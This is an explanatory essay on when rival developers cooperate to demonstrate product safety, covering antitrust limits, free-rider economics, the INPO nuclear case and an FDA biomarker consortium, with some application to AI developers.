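# Why competing developers might work together to show that a new technology is safe, and when regulators should help them

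## What it means to demonstrate safety, alone or together

Companies that develop a new technology usually have to show that it is safe before regulators will allow it or customers will trust it. Their competitors often need much of the same evidence, such as a way to measure a danger, a record of past failures, or a study of a hazard their products share. Competitors sometimes produce this evidence together. Governments have reasons to welcome that, but they also have reason to worry, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to raise prices or hold back products.

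Joby Aero, a US company, developed an electric air taxi before anyone had settled how to prove such an aircraft safe. Its JAS4-1 takes off vertically like a helicopter and then flies on wings. NBAA (2022), the trade association for business aviation, pointed out that the JAS4-1 met neither the definition of an airplane nor that of a rotorcraft, and did not conform to existing airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had planned to treat winged aircraft of this kind as small airplanes with special conditions. In April 2022 it instead moved them to a "special class" process that required separate criteria for each model, as The Air Current's *FAA issues final airworthiness criteria for Joby eVTOL* recounts. The FAA proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft that November, and the final version, *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024),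 took effect on 8 April 2024.

For two years, Joby had no final list of what it would have to prove, and every other maker of a winged air taxi needed its own list. Some questions, such as how a battery pack behaves in a fire, would presumably be much the same for every maker.

### Evidence, and the people it has to persuade

Safety evidence means the test results, operating records, incident data and analysis that a company uses to show how safe its product is. Engineers in several industries organise this evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and AI have since adopted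 it too.

The argument matters as much as the data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim (this model cannot carry out a certain harmful task), the evidence (its scores on a set of tests) and the argument that connects them (a model that fails these tests would also fail the real task). Besides test results, the paper's list of evidence includes comparison with an existing system, expert judgement, mathematical proof, study of a system's inner workings, and data from the field.

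Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for the most capable AI models lean too heavily on the developer's failure to find a problem at release. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. If Feakins and colleagues are right, much of the evidence for a model's safety lies in the company's design records, which are much harder to share than a test score.

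Several audiences read this evidence for different purposes. Lee and colleagues describe how developers use a safety case to show that they designed and tested with the risks in mind, how regulators check it before approval, and how auditors follow it from one version to the next. Buyers and the public see far less, perhaps only a rating or a certificate. After an accident, a judge and jury may read the internal file line by line, already knowing the outcome.

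### Three things rivals can share

**Test methods and benchmarks** transfer most easily from one product to another. A procedure for measuring how quickly a battery fire spreads works on any aircraft with a similar battery. It usually gives a rival little help in building a better aircraft, because it describes how to measure performance without explaining how to achieve it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about rival states. It argues that writing down common protocols carries little risk where all the parties already know the content, and that jointly built benchmarks seem to carry little risk of sabotage or other deliberate harm.

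They also found an exception for techniques that draw out an AI model's best performance. Testers need these techniques to learn the most that a model can do, but the techniques can also improve the product itself. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, which made the instruction useful in evaluations. Some developers then built it into their models' standing instructions. A company that shared such a technique would help its competitors improve their products as well as their tests. The exception seems to apply at least as strongly to firms as to states, because firms sell that performance.

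**Data on hazards and incidents** from one product apply to another to the extent that both can fail from the same cause. Drug side effects show why companies might want to pool these data. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) reports that manufacturers or regulators withdrew 28 drugs from the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007. Serious reactions are rare and scattered around the world, and doctors often miss or misdiagnose them. Several chemically related drugs may also cause the same reaction, so a single manufacturer may never see enough cases to find the pattern. In 2007, the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, backed by six drug companies, began looking for genetic markers of such reactions and publishing its findings. But sharing incident data lets rivals learn from a company's mistakes without making them, so the company may choose not to report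 them.

**Evidence about one particular product** is generally the least useful for showing that other products are safe, while the full file helps a rival most. The complete record on an air taxi would show a competitor which designs failed, what margins the engineers settled on and how they fixed each fault, but it would do very little to prove that the competitor's own aircraft is safe. Evidence does transfer between identical products. If two companies make the same chemical, one toxicity study can serve for both, and a company that obtains a copy avoids paying for its own.

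With AI, product evidence may not even apply to a product's next version. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the system in use can differ from the one tested. What a company lets its rivals examine also varies. In 2025 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models, but only on models already released to the public. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that fear of regulatory scrutiny may have been the reason for this limit.

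### Where cooperation stops being pre-competitive

Companies and agencies often defend shared safety work by calling it pre-competitive. Pre-competitive work can be defined as joint work by rivals on knowledge or methods they all need, before or apart from developing the products on which they compete.

Suppose all carmakers agree on a common crash test, in which they drive their cars into the same barrier at the same speed and take the same measurements from the dummies. They all need the method, and each remains free to build a safer car than the others, so the test fits the definition. But it is not entirely neutral, because the choice of barrier and speed may suit one company's designs. Bucknall and colleagues observe that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests. If the carmakers also promised not to exceed an agreed score, they would limit competition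 over safety.

*A shared list of failures.* This mostly fits, although the failures come from products already on sale, so the work is "apart from" competition rather than "before" it. The antitrust risk depends largely on what the list contains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, considers exchanges of highly technical information, such as data on cyber threats, less likely to raise concerns. It is also less concerned about historical data that an independent third party collects and reports in aggregate. But calculating a failure rate requires dividing the number of failures by the number of units in service, which companies often treat as a commercial secret.

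Suppose three air-taxi makers promise one another not to carry passengers before a certain year, so that all of them can finish their battery tests. Their motive may be sincere, but the promise falls outside the definition because when to enter the market is one of the main things they compete on.

These answers depend on how "pre-competitive" is defined, and no definition is generally accepted. Contreras and Vertinsky collected definitions from the drug industry and its regulators and found that they use different criteria. Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described pre-competitive research as science in which commercial competitors take part together. Read literally, that could cover joint testing of a finished product. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have also stressed that the results should be public, which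 would exclude a list of failures that only the members can see. Under a third definition, research is pre-competitive if sharing it gives no firm an advantage over its peers. Whether it does may change with the market.

Companies can also change which work they treat as pre-competitive. A Pfizer executive said that areas the company then considered competitive might later become pre-competitive. An initiative called Arch2POCM proposed treating all drug development as pre-competitive up to and including Phase II clinical trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Suppliers may disagree with drug companies about what is pre-competitive, because they compete to sell the testing tools that drug companies regard as common equipment.

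Contreras and Vertinsky found no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance or court decision that recognised the term. They think the label is misleading because it reassures companies about early research that may harm competition and discourages later work that would help it. The stage of the work is still relevant. Cooley's *Considerations for Companies Seeking Competitor Collaborations* (2023), a law firm's guide, lists distance from the commercial use of the results among the factors that make joint research less likely to be anticompetitive, though this distance doesn't give immunity.

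### The legal minimum

Antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) restricts agreements and conduct that suppress competition. Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts can fine a convicted corporation up to $100 million, and can fine an individual up to $1 million and impose a prison sentence of up to ten years. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

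Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable, and they have two main ways of deciding. They treat some agreements as per se illegal, which means the agreements are condemned without weighing any benefits. The FTC's examples are price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets. Courts have traditionally treated output restrictions the same way. These are agreements among competitors to make, develop or release less, or to do so later. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The FTC explains that enforcers applying this test look at the kind of agreement, the harm it might do, and whether the companies could reasonably have obtained the same benefits without it.

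The common crash test and the list of failures would most likely fall under the rule of reason, and should usually survive it if the companies keep prices and plans out of the discussion. The release date is in much more danger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, works through a close relative of it, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that AI developers should all pause work when one developer's model shows dangerous capabilities. His answer depends on how the pause comes about:

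- A developer that pauses on its own, without any express or implied agreement, probably does not violate Section 1, because the offence requires an agreement.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause together risk per se condemnation for restricting output.
- Developers that each promise a common outside auditor to pause when any of them fails a test are still restricting output together, but would have some argument for the rule of reason.
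- Developers that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

The argument in the auditor's case rests on *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college sport because teams cannot play without common rules. Whether safe AI also depends on common rules among competitors is an open question, and Felstead calls the argument only "colourable".

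Article 101 of the European Union's main economic treaty prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", which could easily cover a joint delay in research. The article's wording allows an exception for any agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave some competition in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, put the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover and note that the rules apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU.

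Commentators disagree about how much these laws deter useful cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the US agencies for guidance on AI safety work because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration without replacing them. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) rejects as unsubstantiated the idea that enforcement deters beneficial collaborations.

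A company that writes down what it knows about a hazard also has to think about discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In a typical product-liability suit, an injured person claims that a product was defective and asks the manufacturer for its test reports, complaint records and internal messages. In federal courts, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lets a party obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Privileged material, which normally includes confidential legal advice, is exempt.

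Proportionality limits which records a party can demand in litigation. eDiscovery Law summarises a 2016 ruling in litigation over Bard's IVC filters, devices that catch blood clots in a large vein. The court decided that Bard did not have to search its foreign subsidiaries for their communications with foreign regulators, because the messages were only marginally relevant and the search would have been a substantial burden. That reasoning does not protect safety records as such, and an opposing party could ordinarily demand a test report on the device in question.

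### What a regulator can do

Regulators can *convene*, *protect*, *compel* or *prohibit* this kind of cooperation. They can convene it by bringing competitors together and helping them choose a problem to work on. The FDA did this in 2004 with its Critical Path Initiative, which encouraged companies to share data and expertise to produce more reliable tests. Regulators can protect cooperation by limiting what antitrust enforcers or plaintiffs may do with shared work, though some forms of protection need a statute. They can compel it by requiring companies to test, report or hand over data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report on them. Regulators can prohibit cooperation by forbidding an agreement or taking the companies to court.

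One agency seldom holds all four powers. According to Contreras and Vertinsky, the FDA and NIH encouraged drug companies to collaborate on the grounds that the work was pre-competitive, but the antitrust agencies had never accepted that category. The FDA or NIH could therefore invite a company to collaborate without the company having any assurance that the antitrust agencies would allow it.

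## When sharing pays and when a firm leaves the work to others

A regulator may invite companies to cooperate on safety, but a company will normally accept only if it expects to do better inside the group than outside it. Joining pays when:

*benefit of the pooled evidence + gain from a better shared reputation − share of the cost − advantage given away − added liability > payoff from staying out*

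The benefit of sharing might be a quicker approval, or a test that the company no longer has to invent. The public, investors and regulators also tend to judge a whole industry by one firm's accident, and this shared reputation gives a company a stake in its rivals' safety even if it never sees their data. But the material a company discloses can give its competitors an advantage, and it can add to the company's liability because an injured person's lawyers could use the shared records in court.

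A company that refuses to join shared safety work may still benefit from the evidence if the others publish it. A firm that benefits without paying for the work or contributing data is called a free rider.

### Five firms and a $100 million test

Suppose five firms need a method for testing the same hazard. The method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $40 million to each firm. Assume for now that the work reveals no secrets, creates no liability and does not improve the industry's reputation.

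| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer, if anyone may use the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | −$60m | $40m |
| 2 | $50m | −$10m | $40m |
| 3 | $33m | $7m | $40m |
| 4 | $25m | $15m | $40m |
| 5 | $20m | $20m | none left out |

No firm will develop the method alone. If all five split the cost, each gains $20 million. The project will go ahead only if at least three firms pay, so up to two can refuse and still get the method, each gaining $40 million instead of $20 million. Once only three firms are paying, none of them can profit by leaving, because the other two would not go ahead.

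The industry gains $100 million in total whether three firms pay or all five do, but if only three pay, the two free riders take $80 million of it. The more serious danger is that the firms develop the test late or never. Every firm would like to be one of the two that don't pay, and the payoffs don't determine which two those will be. Each can therefore wait for the others to commit, leaving all five without the test in the meantime.

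Now suppose that only firms that pay may use the method. A firm that stays out gets nothing, so all five join. The members welcome each new payer because it lowers their own shares of the cost. They still have to start together, since no firm wants to commit money before it knows that enough others will. A regulator could help simply by convening them.

A firm with a technical lead may refuse even then. Suppose one of the five must disclose data to join, and keeping the data secret is worth $25 million to it. It would lose $5 million by joining (40 − 20 − 25), so it stays out. If the other four can manage without its data, each pays $25 million and gains a net $15 million.

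They could also offer the leader a discount. If it paid $12 million, it would gain $3 million by joining. The other four would pay $22 million each and gain $18 million each, which is more than they would gain without the leader. But if secrecy were worth $45 million to the leader, the other four would have to pay it to join, and they would pay more than its membership saved them. They would agree only if the data were also valuable to them. If they refused, a regulator that needed the data would have to consider compelling the leader to disclose them. Some chemical regulators require firms to disclose data in return for a share of what the data cost to produce.

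*Share to Scare* (Jansen 2023) models a similar decision for two competitors. A firm that reveals an efficient technology may discourage its rival from producing as much, but the rival can then copy the technology at no cost. Jansen finds that at most one of the two firms tends to share, and that the incentive is strongest for middling technologies, because the expected loss from copying grows faster than the gain from discouraging the rival as the technology improves. The model concerns production methods, which usually help a rival more than test results do, so it probably overstates how reluctant firms are to share safety evidence in general. It fits the leader in the example better, because detailed safety data can reveal how a product works.

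Jansen also cites a 2004 survey of companies that used embedded Linux, a free operating system that its users can modify. About 80 per cent of the hardware companies said that losing competitive advantage was at least a somewhat important reason for keeping code private. But 45 per cent agreed that they published code because good code improved their technical reputation.

That kind of reputation belongs to the firm that publishes, but safety work can also improve the reputation of the whole industry. Suppose that the test method also reassures the public, and that this is worth $15 million to every firm, whether it paid or not. Two firms would now each be willing to fund the method alone, because each would gain 40 + 15 − 50, or $5 million. The method is more likely to be developed, but up to three firms can now free ride instead of two. A shared reputation gives every firm a reason to want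 the work done, but little reason to pay for it if others will do it anyway.

### Trust and the risk of going first

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse a closely related choice in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, each of two AI companies either cooperates by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or defects by investing less so that it can move faster. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over their products.

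Each company has four possible payoffs. It gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and the other does not, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation, cooperating is rational when:

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

Two companies have a collective action problem when neither finds it rational to cooperate, even though both would prefer that they both cooperate than that neither does. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something a firm weighs when deciding whether to take part in joint safety work.

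| Factor | In the formula | In the firm's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | higher *p* | Confidence that the others will pay and disclose |
| Shared upside | higher *a* | Benefit of the pooled evidence and the better reputation |
| Low exposure | higher *b* | Smaller cost, lost advantage and liability if the others do not reciprocate |
| Low advantage | lower *c* | Smaller payoff from staying out while the others do the work |
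| Shared downside | lower *d* | Worse result for everyone if nobody does the work |

The five-firm example shows how these factors interact, if one treats the other four firms as a single player. When anyone may use the method, *a* is $20 million, *b* is −$60 million, *c* is $40 million and *d* is zero. No amount of trust will persuade a firm to join, because even if it is certain the others will pay, it gains $40 million by staying out and only $20 million by joining. Restricting the method to payers reduces *c* to zero, and the firm then joins if it is more than 75 per cent sure the others will pay. If each firm also expects to lose $30 million, through an accident or harsher regulation, when nobody develops the test, the confidence it needs falls to 60 per cent. And if the contract returns everyone's money unless all five sign, *b* is no longer a loss and almost any chance of success is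 enough for a firm to join.

A contract of that kind is easy to write for money but much harder for data, because a company cannot take back what its rivals have read. Companies can reduce this risk by disclosing a little at a time, which Askell and colleagues recommend for openness in general because it lowers the temptation to defect at any one stage.

Askell and colleagues worry mainly about speed. Safety work takes time, and the first company to release a product may win customers, data and staff that later companies cannot easily win back. If one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to follow. They expect this pressure to be stronger when the leading companies are close together. It should be weaker when the companies face the same choice repeatedly, because a company that stops cooperating can expect retaliation.

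They concede that first-mover advantages in AI may be weak, because a later entrant can learn from the pioneer's research and wait until the rules are clearer. They therefore present the analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market quickly, do not push each other into taking dangerous shortcuts. In their view, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Real companies also have many options between full cooperation and none, and may disagree about whether a rival has kept its word.

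### Where competition raises spending on safety

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. The firms bear the losses from these mistakes, mainly through penalties and damage to their reputations.

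The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and then chooses how much to sell. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes sales from its rivals. For five firms whose products are halfway along Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one firm's accident costs raises its profit by about 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's total profit. The difference comes out of its rivals' profits.

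The provider, however, may spend too little on safety training. Every firm benefits from this training, as with the common test method in the five-firm example, but the provider bargains with each firm separately and captures only part of the value it creates. The firms as a group would sometimes be willing to pay for more safety training than they get, but separate negotiations do not produce that payment.

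The finding of overinvestment compares firms' safety spending with the level that would maximize industry profit, so it does not show that products are safer than the public would want. Tsoy also uses a broader measure that adds consumers' gains from the product. On that measure, two competing firms never overspend, and five firms do so only when their products are fairly close substitutes. The broader measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy considers in an appendix.

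In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, and a high enough minimum increases it. But a very strict minimum can make firms give up the language model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, which the government could partly fund by taxing the companies involved, might help with the collective action problem.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer as training data increase. It also assumes that the firms are alike and that the technology does not let any firm drive out its competitors. The model is a reasonable argument for sharing the cost of safety training against everyday mistakes, but it is of little use for judging a rare accident that could kill many people or discredit a whole industry.

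### What the first applicant pays

The first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA applies before the agency has settled what evidence to ask for, much as Joby did at the FAA. Later applicants can follow the approval path it established. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval than the companies that followed them, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimated the cost of such a delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

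Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device's technology was, but fell meaningfully once objective guidelines were available. In Stern's 2014 conference abstract, which covers 1977 to 2007, approval times were about 40 per cent shorter after the FDA issued formal guidance. *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, a summary of the research from Smith School of Business, reports that guidance on nine devices cut followers' approval times by 6.1 months. Much of the pioneers' delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what they had to prove, rather than from how unusual their devices were. Companies could reduce that uncertainty by developing a common test method, or the regulator could publish one.

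The study shows that followers had an advantage, but it does not show that any company deliberately waited for a rival to go first. A pioneer may have the market to itself for a while, which could be worth more than the months it loses. Earlier research on drugs found the opposite pattern, with early applicants getting the regulatory advantage.

### What Three Mile Island cost other utilities

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania failed. Its owner, General Public Utilities, cut its dividend and told shareholders in May that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped pay for the accident. Economists could use the accident to measure shared reputation by checking whether investors revalued other utilities that had played no part in it.

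*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examined utility share prices after the accident. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents on US Utilities* (Aktar, 2005) summarises the results. Five weeks after the accident, the average relative fall for 83 utilities was 4 per cent. The fall was 6.6 per cent for utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power, and 6.9 per cent for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island plant.

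Aktar's own analysis covered 88 utilities over the four trading days after the accident. Each additional ten percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a further fall of about half a per cent. Utilities already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, lost about 2.6 per cent more than others. Investors apparently marked down the whole industry but distinguished between utilities, so a utility's own safety record still had some value.

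Part of the loss probably reflected what investors expected regulators to do. Bowen and colleagues note that after the accident the NRC delayed certification of newly completed plants, safety rules became stricter, and utilities cancelled several proposed plants. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), a symposium paper, put the cost of the necessary modifications at about $50 million per plant. A company can therefore face years of extra expense after a rival's accident, even if its own customers never lose confidence in it.

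Other economists found no lasting loss. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared 17 utilities that operated their own reactors with 28 that had no nuclear plants, using sixty weeks of returns on either side of the accident. Neither group drifted persistently up or down afterwards. When they adjusted for changes in risk and for correlation between successive weeks' returns, they found no abnormal returns, even for General Public Utilities. That last result makes their adjusted test less convincing, because a method that detects no significant loss at a company on the edge of bankruptcy would probably miss a 4 per cent loss elsewhere.

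The studies also measure effects over different periods, and shares can fall for five weeks but recover within sixty. Evidence from the bond market suggests some effect across the industry. In *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986) found that investors demanded more compensation for the risk of holding utility bonds, whether or not the utility had nuclear plants. On balance, the accident seems to have imposed a modest cost on other utilities' investors, though how long it lasted is less clear.

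### How the utilities came to inspect each other

Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all their plants. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), they supported it because they recognised that each utility's actions affect all the others. Its board consisted of fourteen utility executives, and its $81.6 million budget for 2007 came mainly from members' dues.

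INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant and compare its work with standards that often exceed the legal ones. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. The plant's owner receives a written report and a numerical score, which both sides keep confidential. All members receive lessons about equipment failures and operating mistakes. Members agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage and avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits.

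A utility could ignore confidential advice, but INPO has some power over its members through their insurance. Staff from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, read the evaluation reports at INPO's office and look for anything that could affect whether a member is insurable. If a utility will not fix a serious problem, INPO can raise it with the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

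The NRC still inspects plants and enforces the law, and its staff may observe some of INPO's work. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, INPO must make sure someone reports it. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO's agreement with the NRC may explain why people generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme.

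INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its potential output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from stricter regulation or longer experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

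Members also had a private reason to take part, because better operation saved them money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports Place's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

Unlike most developers of new technology, the utilities barely competed with one another. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices. A utility could teach another how to avoid a shutdown without losing customers to it, so it gave away almost no competitive advantage. When deregulation later introduced some competition, the utilities continued to share safety information but kept certain cost and marketing data to themselves. Air-taxi makers and AI developers would usually give away much more, because they compete for the same customers with the products their rivals would inspect.

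New reactor companies may find INPO less attractive than the utilities did. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most new developers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings the utilities describe. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of these developers, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

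These companies benefit from the reputation existing plants have built, and an accident at one of their reactors could damage every utility. To that extent they may be free riding, though many are still years away from generating electricity. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies, and insurers may eventually push others to join.

The regulator's support may weaken at the same time. The NRC planned to reduce its inspections of power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, defended such plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if INPO works partly because the NRC can impose penalties, the NRC cannot safely substitute INPO's process for its own inspections.

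### When safety rules keep competitors out

Established companies may support common safety requirements because the requirements are expensive, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose they persuade a regulator to require a yearly test that costs each company $20 million. A company that sells a million units a year pays $20 per unit, while a new competitor that sells 50,000 pays $400. The established companies might welcome the test even if it did little for safety, because they would gain more from weaker competition than they spent on testing.

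*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) explains why a regulator might listen to incumbents even without corruption. In their model, the companies know whether an innovation is good for society, and the regulator does not. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so they recommend approval whenever they would profit, whatever the harm. The incumbent already earns money from the existing product, so its recommendation to approve is more believable. But it will not recommend an innovation that would let a competitor replace it. The more companies compete to develop the innovation, the more likely the incumbent is to lose, and the less the regulator learns.

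Their historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s the dominant company, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator could not test these claims and heavily restricted FM, which delayed its wide use by more than a decade. RCA captured much of the benefit when FM finally arrived.

RCA was one company lobbying for itself, so the case does not show that joint safety work has the same purpose. The model also assumes that companies can offer the regulator only their word. Callander and Li say it does not apply where companies can provide hard information about outcomes. A sound common test would provide some of that information, which an entrant could use to prove its case without relying on the regulator's trust.

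Evidence from medical devices fits both sides of this argument. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device, companies produced more and better new technologies. The largest increases came from smaller firms and firms with less regulatory experience. More firms also entered the market, and prices for procedures that used the devices fell. Approval costs therefore seem to burden small companies most, although this does not show that incumbents had asked for the rules. Stern, however, found that one kind of rule, published guidelines, shortened the wait for approval.

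The rule that prevents free riding can also keep out new firms. In the five-firm example, every firm joined once the group restricted the method to firms that paid. Now suppose the method is worth only $10 million to a start-up. The start-up will not pay a full share of the cost, so it cannot use the method. If the regulator requires the test, the start-up cannot sell its product either.

Basing the fee on size would help, and INPO already charges members by how many plant sites and reactors they have. If the five firms admitted the start-up for $5 million, their shares would fall from $20 million to $19 million each. Unless admitting the start-up created other costs, a group that refused would be giving up money, and a regulator should ask what the group expected to gain by keeping the start-up out.

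## Drug makers and the tests for kidney damage

Every drug company needs to know whether a new compound harms the kidneys. For about a century, companies have checked with the same two blood tests, which measure creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN). These waste products build up when the kidneys stop filtering properly. But kidneys have so much spare capacity that a drug can injure them well before either level rises.

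This matters less in animal studies, because a pathologist can examine the kidney under a microscope. In human trials, researchers do not take kidney biopsies just to watch for side effects. A company may therefore abandon a compound that injures the kidneys of rats, because it would have no early warning of the same injury in people. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) cites estimates that only 40 to 60 per cent of toxic effects seen in animals predict toxicity in human trials, so some of the abandoned drugs would probably have been safe. It also cites unpublished findings from Merck that kidney injury was the second most common reason for dropping a compound, after liver injury.

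A urine test that detected injury early would help every company in this position. Drug companies had developed similar safety tests in their own laboratories but had trouble getting regulators to rely on them.

### Why a company's own test was not enough

These private tests were of little use to the FDA because no independent party had validated them. A company could use its own urine marker to choose between compounds, but if it cited the marker as evidence that a drug was safe, FDA reviewers could not tell how often the marker missed an injury. To find out, someone would have to test the marker on many compounds, both harmful and harmless, preferably in more than one laboratory.

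Companies sometimes do such work alone when a single drug might repay it. Bristol-Myers Squibb obtained three favourable opinions from the European regulator on markers for selecting patients for trials of one Alzheimer's drug. According to *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, these were the only three of the regulator's nine favourable opinions on markers between 2008 and 2020 that a company had sought for a specific drug programme. But a kidney test helps every drug a little, including competitors' drugs, so one product is unlikely to justify the cost.

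On 16 March 2006, the FDA and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path) announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. The FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International had founded C-Path, a non-profit organisation in Tucson, Arizona, the year before. Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006) lists eight drug companies among the first members, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. Under the original plan, each company would disclose the details of a test it had developed, and another member would repeat it to see whether the result held. C-Path would then send the combined results to the FDA, which would issue guidelines recommending the tests it found reliable.

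Besides inviting the companies, the FDA gave C-Path $675,000 for the first year of the collaboration. It also advised the consortium without joining it, contributed animal studies from its own laboratory, and would eventually judge the results. In *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, Woosley (2010) described the aim as a scientific consensus between the people who would use a method and the people who would have to accept it. Woosley ran C-Path at the time and called it "neutral ground".

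### Sharing a test without sharing a drug

A company can prove that a kidney marker works without revealing anything about its next product. Every laboratory in the consortium's kidney project tested cisplatin, a cancer drug, and gentamicin, an antibiotic. Doctors already knew that both could damage the kidneys. A competitor who read the results would learn that a certain protein rises in the urine when cisplatin injures a rat, which is useful but wouldn't help it copy a drug. One of Merck's other test compounds appears in the FDA's review as "carbapenem A", which gives its chemical class but not its identity.

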